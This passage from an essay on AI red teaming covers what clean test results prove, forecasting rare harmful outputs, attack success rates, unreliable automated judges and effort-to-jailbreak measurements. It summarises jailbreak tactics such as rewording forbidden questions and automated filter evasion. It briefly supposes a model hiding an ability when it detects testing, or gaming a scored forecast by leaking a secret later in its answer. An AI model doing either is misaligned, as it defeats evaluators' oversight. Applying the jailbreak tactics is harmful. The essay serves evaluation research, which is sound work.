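Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams concentrate on flaws in finished models. They propose red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how the project could affect different groups. A red team at the bank could ask whether the assistant needs access to account details or only has to explain the bank's products.

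With the wider scope, a team that spends part of its two weeks questioning the business plan has less time to attack the assistant. Microsoft's example of the flaw in the video application supports looking beyond the model, but the testers found that flaw in something the company had already built.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, which let members of the public test systems companies had already built but gave them no direct say in systems still under development. Singh and colleagues think these events help people learn how AI fails, but ask whether organisers are protecting the public or using it as a resource.

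The collections of prompts that testers reuse have a related problem. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate such collections. They also compared four popular collections and found that each defines harm differently. AdvBench, for example, has 500 entries and counts an answer as harmful if it violates the model's safety constraints. Their main finding is that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user.

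Suppose the bank's assistant persuades a customer already in debt to take out another loan, over ten polite messages. No single message breaks a rule, so a test that grades one answer at a time would probably pass the assistant. A debt adviser would recognise the harm immediately.

Interviews with a few dozen people can't reveal how many harms red teams miss. The objection still challenges the core of the security view, because testers can discover an unlisted failure only if they would recognise it as one. Microsoft's red-team operations involving distressed users and gender stereotypes partly address this objection, but someone at the company still decides which users the testers imitate.

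### Results that depend on the team

The main difficulty with this view is that the findings depend heavily on who tests, for how long and with what access. In a passage quoted by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing software, NIST's profile for generative AI links the quality of red-team results to the team's background and expertise. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech but is less reliable in fields such as medicine, where they needed human specialists.

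In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). It explained that no internal team can fully replicate the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find many of the highest-risk failures. The alliance supports 18 university groups on six continents, with no conditions on the money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. One of the groups, at the University of Washington, received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). Gifts like this may broaden research, but they don't guarantee that anyone with the right knowledge will test a given product before its release.

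Results are also hard to compare because they depend on the team. Suppose the bank is choosing between two suppliers. One supplier's red team had three weeks and access to the source code, and found twelve serious failures. The other's had three days and access only to the chat window, and found four. The bank can't tell from this which assistant is safer, because the counts might have been reversed if the teams had swapped places. A supplier that wants a short list of failures can also get one by hiring a weaker team.

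Security specialists can reply that benchmarks should handle comparisons, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that red-team findings can inform new benchmarks. This division of labour is sensible, but the bank still has no comparison of the failures that no benchmark covers yet, which are the ones it hired a red team to find.

Regression tests don't solve this either, because they repeat old attacks, not the search that found them. Engineers can rerun a simulator search for dangerous road scenarios with the same settings, but a person who has found a leak can't look for it again without knowing where it is. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced work with NIST on more systematic and reproducible adversarial assessments, including shared datasets and workflows. A shared workflow would make it easier to see what each team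 did, but teams that all follow the same one may overlook the same failures.

The bank has the same problem when it compares its assistant with last year's version. If this year's team finds twice as many failures, the assistant may have become worse or the team may be better. The bank can start to separate these explanations if both reports record the testers' hours, skills and access. It could also have this year's team spend part of its time attacking last year's version.

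## What a test that finds no failure shows

The safety case for the bank's chat assistant claimed that nobody can see another customer's account, on the evidence that a red team had tried for two weeks and failed. A developer may likewise decide that a model is below a capability threshold because it failed every dangerous task in a test. Security specialists object that the testers may have missed something. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

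Much of this dispute can be settled with arithmetic, because the value of a null result depends on how many independent trials the testers ran, how rare the failure would be and how likely the test was to find it.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to a proportion p of requests of a certain kind, independently each time. The probability that n requests all get harmless answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a test of 100 requests will find nothing 37% of the time, so a clean result would be no surprise. Testers usually want a test long enough that a clean result would happen at most 5% of the time:

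(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956. Conversely, if 520 requests produce no failures, the tester can rule out rates above 0.57%, or about one in 174.

"Rule out" here means with 95% confidence: a clean test would have been unlikely if the rate were at or above the limit. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. An assessor with good reasons to expect a high rate may still suspect that the clean result was due to chance.

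### What driverless cars have shown

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

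That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show that the cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. Much less driving is needed for more common events, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

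Driverless taxis have since covered nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. Waymo, the largest source of public data, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

An independent study by IIHS, an American road safety institute, found a similar pattern. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded incidents that a person would probably not have reported to the police, such as minor scrapes, which left 64 crashes. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The injury crash rate was 81% lower than for humans, close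 to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Deaths are still too rare to assess this way, so Waymo doesn't yet report them separately. At the national rate from 2013, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The national rate also includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

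Waymo drove these miles over many software releases while running a public taxi service. They are good evidence of how safe the fleet has been, but they couldn't have justified the decision to carry the first passengers. Waymo uses a safety case for such decisions. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

Counting failures works for the cars because they drive enormous distances and nobody is looking for ways to make them fail, as thieves do with the bank's assistant.

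### How far a clean benchmark should shift an opinion

An assessor deciding on a release also wants to know how much a clean result should change her mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses. Say that an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of the prompts in some category, and an acceptable one to half as many, 0.05%. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the probabilities of a clean result are:

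- Unsafe model: 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 59%
- Acceptable model: 0.9995⁵²⁰ ≈ 77%

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and the assessor multiplies her odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. If she thought the chance was 50%, she should now think it is 44%. Kaur measures this shift in bits, where halving the odds is one bit, so this result provides 0.38 bits.

A clean result is much weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. If both rates are ten times higher, the probabilities become 0.5% and 7.4%. The same clean benchmark then provides 3.8 bits of evidence and lowers the assessor's estimate from 50% to 7%.

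How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before the test, the assessor should release it only if the test reduces the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

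No practical benchmark is big enough to test for very rare failures. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the maximum. If the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result on all 100,000 wouldn't even halve the odds. For failures this rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. No one knows whether failures in any weapons category are that rare, because hardly anyone has measured the rates.

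The maximum number of prompts is a guess based on budgets, and cheaper automated testing could raise it, but ten times as many prompts only extend the test to failures ten times rarer. A stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful can also help, because it makes failures more common and so easier to rule out, although the test then partly measures a milder kind of harm.

The choice of hypotheses has a limited effect. If "acceptable" meant a model that never gives a harmful answer, the clean result on 520 prompts would carry 0.75 bits instead of 0.38, which is still very little.

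### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

Kaur also compares a clean result with a result of exactly one failure, again for 520 prompts and an acceptable rate of half the unsafe rate:

| Unsafe rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards acceptable | 2.77 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards acceptable | 0.88 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards acceptable | 0.63 bits towards unsafe |
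| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards unsafe |

Finding one failure is stronger evidence than finding none if the unsafe rate is below about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if the rate is above that. With 100,000 prompts, this threshold falls to about 0.0007%.

Kaur uses this to argue that critics have become too dismissive of benchmarks. But in the top two rows, a single failure also favours the acceptable model. If the unsafe rate is 1%, an unsafe model would produce about five failures and an acceptable one about three, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. A single failure is both evidence of danger and weaker evidence than a test with no failures only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

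A single failure matters much more if the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, which is usually what security specialists are asking. Suppose a tester gets the assistant to reveal another customer's balance and reproduces the result, and her method would wrongly report such a leak in only 1% of assistants that don't have one. By Kaur's calculation, the odds that the leak exists rise a hundredfold. If the leak occurs very rarely, a benchmark that finds no leak barely changes those odds.

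### Eight benchmarks and nine disclosures

Kaur checked the sizes of eight benchmarks against these bounds. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them could rule out a failure rate of 1%. None of the eight could rule out 0.1%, because the largest has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

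Comparing two models is harder. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chance is 23% with AdvBench and 59% with the largest benchmark. If a developer tests a new model on AdvBench and finds no significant improvement over the old one, the new model could easily still give harmful answers half as often.

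The audit assumes the failure rates and takes only the number of prompts from each benchmark, so it doesn't rank the benchmarks by quality. They also measure different things. XSTest mainly checks whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

The prompts may also be unlike what people type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

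Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer disclosures found that only one result came with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. Without the total, a reader can't calculate even the simple bound. No result came with enough information about how the trials were related. The newest disclosure dates from May 2025, so current ones may be better.

In 2023, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had produced a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of these were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful, so the total could be between about 5 and 18 responses, or 0.3% to 1.1%. The rate per response matters more for a release because users receive responses.

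### Why similar prompts count for less

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one request that begins by asking it to play a chemist, it will probably refuse 24 others worded almost the same way, so the other 24 add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 25 prompts in a family and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts then gives about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above about 2%, rather than above 0.57%. If each family always got the same response, the 520 prompts would give about as much information as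 21 independent ones.

Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Clustering makes an unsafe model more likely to pass a test without any failures. The same problem arose with the five camera images of one pedestrian in low sun.

### Why a red-team campaign counts as one trial

An expert who attacks the bank's assistant bases each attempt on the response to the last one. If all 100 of her attempts fail, Kaur counts one trial, because they all depend on the same person's ideas and blind spots. A second independent trial requires a different operator, or an automated attacker started from a new random state, and neither may use anything learned in the first campaign. A team of five people who share notes for two weeks has also completed only one trial.

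The zero-failure bound supports the security specialists' view that a failed attack proves little. After one failed attack, it rules out only a success rate above 95% among similar teams. Even if 20 independent teams all failed, up to 14% of such teams might still succeed.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence about whether a fault exists, if the campaign would probably have found it. In Kaur's example, a campaign finds the fault in 90% of unsafe models and reports a failure in 10% of acceptable ones. It therefore finds nothing in 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones:

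0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9, or 3.17 bits

A red-team campaign that found no failures would lower the assessor's estimate that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. The 520 prompts, at an unsafe rate of 0.1%, provided only 0.38 bits of evidence, and a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match the campaign. But the campaign's two rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real red team, so the comparison shows only how valuable a good campaign could be.

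A high attack success rate isn't enough to make a clean result informative. If the campaign also reports a failure in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result carries only 0.58 bits of information. At 90%, it carries none, because acceptable and unsafe models are equally likely to produce it. The value of a clean result depends heavily on how often the campaign misses faults. If it missed the fault in 1% of unsafe models instead of 10%, and still reported a failure in the original 10% of acceptable models, a clean result would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 90 instead of 9.

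### Checking that the testers could find the fault

To estimate how often a test misses a fault, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The bank could plant a leak in a copy of its assistant and give it to a red team without mentioning the leak. The developer of a language model could run its weapons tests on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability.

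The zero-failure bound also applies to the controls. If a red team finds the leak in all ten copies it attacks, the bank can conclude only that the team misses fewer than 26% of such leaks. A later clean campaign would provide 1.8 bits of evidence at that miss rate, instead of 3.17, assuming the same 10% rate for acceptable models. The team would have to find all of 29 planted leaks to show that it misses fewer than 10%. This would take more than a year at two weeks per leak, so extensive controls are much more practical for automated attacks than for human teams.

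Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Engineers can plant only the kinds of leak they have thought of, but the bank hired the red team partly to find others. A model that detects it is being tested could also suppress an ability that the control reveals, which would make the test look more sensitive than it is.

The bank also needs to know how often the campaign reports a failure in an acceptable assistant. This rate is even harder to measure because it requires assistants known to be acceptable. Kaur recommends using an upper limit for it, which understates the value of a clean result.

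Even a few controls can expose a bad test, though. If a team misses three of four planted leaks, the bank knows not to rely much on the team's clean report.

### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound doesn't include anything the assessor knew before the test. For example, a driverless car might have a simple backup system without machine learning that engineers have thoroughly checked and that can bring the car to a safe stop. It seems reasonable to require less road testing for this car than for one without a backup. Bayesian statistics allows this by having the assessor assign probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test and update them afterwards. But if the test finds few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and she can rarely justify all of them.

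Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its safety target". Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider every set of starting probabilities that fits the belief and use the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. If the test finds no failures, the worst case has two possibilities. Either the car only just meets its target rate, ε, or it is only just worse than the rate the assessor wants to rule out, p. If her starting confidence is θ, her confidence after n clean miles is at least:

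θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that the car's fatality rate is below the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and the car's target is 100 times lower. The formula gives these distances:

| Starting confidence that the car meets its target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
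| 95% | None |

The car needs only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles if the evidence about its design is strong, but more than 275 million if that evidence is weak. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible level. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test at all, which is dangerous if her confidence is misplaced.

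The starting confidence therefore needs good support. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, checks of the backup systems and the record of similar systems. For example, the assessor could ask what fraction of systems that passed the same checks later turned out to have no safety faults.

If someone dies during the test, the method requires many more miles. The worst case now includes the possibility that a car meeting its target would be so safe that a death was almost impossible. The death would then suggest that the car doesn't meet the target. If the lowest believable rate is one death in 10¹⁵ miles, a figure Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration, the required distance rises from the 69 million miles in the table to about 1.6 billion.

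These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, that each mile is independent of the others, and that the car and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates* requires the tests to use the software version that the claim covers, so a company that retrains its car can't simply count the earlier miles. Zhao and colleagues have a separate method for changed versions, but it requires evidence about how the old and new failure rates are related.

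*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the assumption that tests are independent. It shows that consecutive failures require more testing afterwards than the same number of separate failures. It also points out that an assessor can't expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. For simpler protection software, the assessor may be able to argue that there are none.

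Poor records can also undermine the method. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's plans. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. In their made-up log, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two failures of each kind. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such incomplete data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Classifying failures is also difficult, because once the car has braked, engineers have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't.

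The assumptions are much harder to defend for attacks on the bank's assistant. There is no long record of similar assistants that passed the same checks and then resisted thieves, so the starting confidence would be mostly opinion. The failure rate isn't constant either, since it could rise suddenly if someone published a successful attack. The method works better for ordinary mistakes, such as quoting the wrong interest rate, provided the bank's customers keep asking similar questions and the supplier doesn't update the model.

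## Whether test results predict failures in use

The calculations for null results assume that a system fails as often in use as in the test. Suppose 1% of a red team's attempts get past the safeguards of the bank's chat assistant. Numerical modellers want to put that 1% into a formula, alongside the number of criminals and the damage each can do. Critics reply that the 1% describes only those testers, those prompts and that version of the assistant. The evidence mostly supports the modellers when later queries resemble the tested ones. Otherwise, it mostly supports the critics.

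### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A tester who sends each query once will probably record a refusal and can't tell from it how likely the query is to produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

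They then look at the queries with the highest chances, because much of the risk is concentrated there. The more queries people send, the higher the highest chance is likely to be, and Jones and colleagues found that it grows in a regular way. They convert each chance p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

At the highest risk scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

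Here is an invented example with two points instead of ten. The bank tests 1,000 queries that try to extract another customer's details. One query in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of working, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third. If the line holds, it falls by another third each time the number of queries rises tenfold:

| One query in | −ln p | Chance that the query works |
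|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

With 100,000 such queries, the bank should expect the worst one to work about one time in eight. A tester who sent each of the original 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no leak.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on four of Anthropic's models, using queries that another model had written to elicit dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance of success for any single query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size and number of later queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

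A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer about a failure that the test missed, but it leaves a damage estimate very uncertain. If the forecast for the bank's worst query is 13%, the true figure could easily be 1.3%.

The same method can forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even when no single query is very likely to cause one. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure will produce one failure on average.

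### Making rare failures cheaper to measure

Sending every query thousands of times is expensive, but sending each one only a few times can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so the single-answer test did not show the difference between the two models.

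Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid taking so many samples. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the copy gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each time the copy gives it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare failure.

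A more efficient measurement can still use the wrong queries. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a query's chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording poorly predicts the risk when thousands of people phrase the same request differently. However, estimates for a whole set of queries did predict the average and worst risk among queries the researchers had held back.

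### When later queries are of a different kind

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They tested extrapolation by at most a factor of a thousand. A developer with a billion queries a day would have to extrapolate much further, with no data to show that the trend remains linear.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on chatbot users' prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, a far shorter extrapolation than from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was about 60 times too low.

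This can happen when the test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test prompts then describes only the common kinds. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each topic by giving a language model a single instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than those of real users.

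Schwarzer and Niekum suggest fine-tuning a model so that a forecast from a few prompts matches its results on many. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the method requires samples of the rare prompts for training, which a developer may not have. A model could also learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer, after the part that is scored. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this and found no leaks in the fine-tuned models' longer answers.

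### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers more often report an attack success rate than a forecast, and that rate depends on what they count. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two suppliers with identical assistants could therefore report 1% and 63%, if the first counts successful attempts and the second tries each request 100 times and counts the requests that worked at least once.

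The bank can't always calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If every request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, about 63% of requests will work at least once in 100 attempts. But if one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the rate stays at 1% however often the testers try. The average single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so the bank needs results for each request.

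Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two ways to get around a model's safety training. The new method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request, and the older one had only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time.

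Chouldechova and colleagues also tested simple repetition. They sent unaltered harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and it answered 83% of them at least once. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods on the same model, the best method reached 88% and many others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an attack method needs to outperform simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

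Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity to be measured with a threat model that specifies what counts as success, what attackers want and the conditions they work under. The test prompts must then fit that threat model. Of the ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities in one published set, they judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a set may just mean that the model answers reasonable questions.

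They exempt red teams that look for examples of failure and don't report rates.

### How a faulty judge distorts the rate

Testers usually use a program to decide which of a model's thousands of answers are harmful. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a testing tool that reported many successful attacks on a model. When they read the answers, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that simple programs that search for telltale phrases catch about 90% of successful attacks but also flag about 30% of harmless replies.

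Suppose such a judge grades 1,000 attacks, of which 2% really succeed:

| | Flagged as successful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless replies | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 312 flagged replies, or about 6%, are real successes. The tester would report an attack success rate of 31% when the true rate is 2%.

If she knows the judge's error rates, she can work backwards:

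true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.312 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 2%

But when real successes are rare, a small change in the estimated false alarm rate greatly changes the corrected result. If she estimates the false alarm rate at 29%, she gets a true success rate of 3.6%, but if she estimates it at 31%, she gets 0.3%. People would have to check thousands of harmless replies by hand to estimate the false alarm rate that precisely.

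A judge's errors can also make equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports a success rate of 60%. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

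A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it rechecks the 312 flagged replies, confirming 85% of the real successes and wrongly confirming 10% of the harmless replies. That leaves about 15 real successes and 29 false alarms, so about a third of the replies still flagged are real successes. Noumi and colleagues warn that the benefit shrinks if both judges tend to fail on the same replies, as the same model with two different prompts probably would.

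Some errors make a system look safer than it is. Testing tools often record an attack as failed when the judge couldn't grade the answer, for example because a filter cut it off halfway. Noumi and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the attack was working. They recommend reporting ungraded answers as a separate category.

### Measuring effort instead of probability

A success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, so some testers measure how long it takes to break the safeguards, as in the safety case for misuse safeguards.

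*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large test, Anthropic's bug bounty for a prototype set of filters. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer all ten questions in a forbidden set. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) from usage logs and participants' own reports. Participants submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

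If universal jailbreaks were found at a constant rate, the zero-failure bound would put the average effort to find one above roughly 1,600 hours. But hours from different people can't simply be added together. The average active participant spent about 26 hours, so the result is weak evidence of what one skilled person could do in 500 hours. Many of the 183 participants may also have tried the same ideas.

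That version of the filters was also too strict for any company to sell, blocking about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service. The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks if the payouts had required more than half the detail.

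### What later tests of effort found

Most later measurements appear in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's testers at the AI Security Institute, or in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank CNAS. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured effort in dollars and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks.

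| Source | System | Effort | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Unnamed model | 10 minutes | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | Unnamed model released six months later | Over 7 hours | Yes |
| CNAS, on Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's defences, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | No |
| CNAS, on the UK institute's tests | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Under 6 hours | Yes |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | $58 | Yes |
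| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Up to an estimated $14,000 | No |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours shows that developers can make attacks much harder. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. For another model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a biological jailbreak and ten minutes to find one in a different area. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

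More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Across models from several companies, the institute found almost no correlation between scores on a science test and resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will take as many hours to break as last year's did, even if the new one is more capable.

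The results also depend heavily on who is attacking. FAR.AI's dollar figures are for a low-effort attacker who combines known tricks at random, and it describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, compares 1,000 random combinations with 500 guided by experts. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Claude Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, yet according to CNAS, the UK institute's experts had developed a jailbreak for it within hours in June. Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards in between, but the $14,000 was not an estimate of what an expert would need.

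The effort an attack takes can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, the UK institute published an automated method that learns which distorted versions of a request get through a filter, and CNAS credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find. A January estimate of how long an attack takes could have been out of date by March.

The hours measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but most criminals would only need to copy one. In the institute's ten-minute test, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public. Measured effort therefore predicts attacks by people who work alone better than attacks by people who share jailbreaks.

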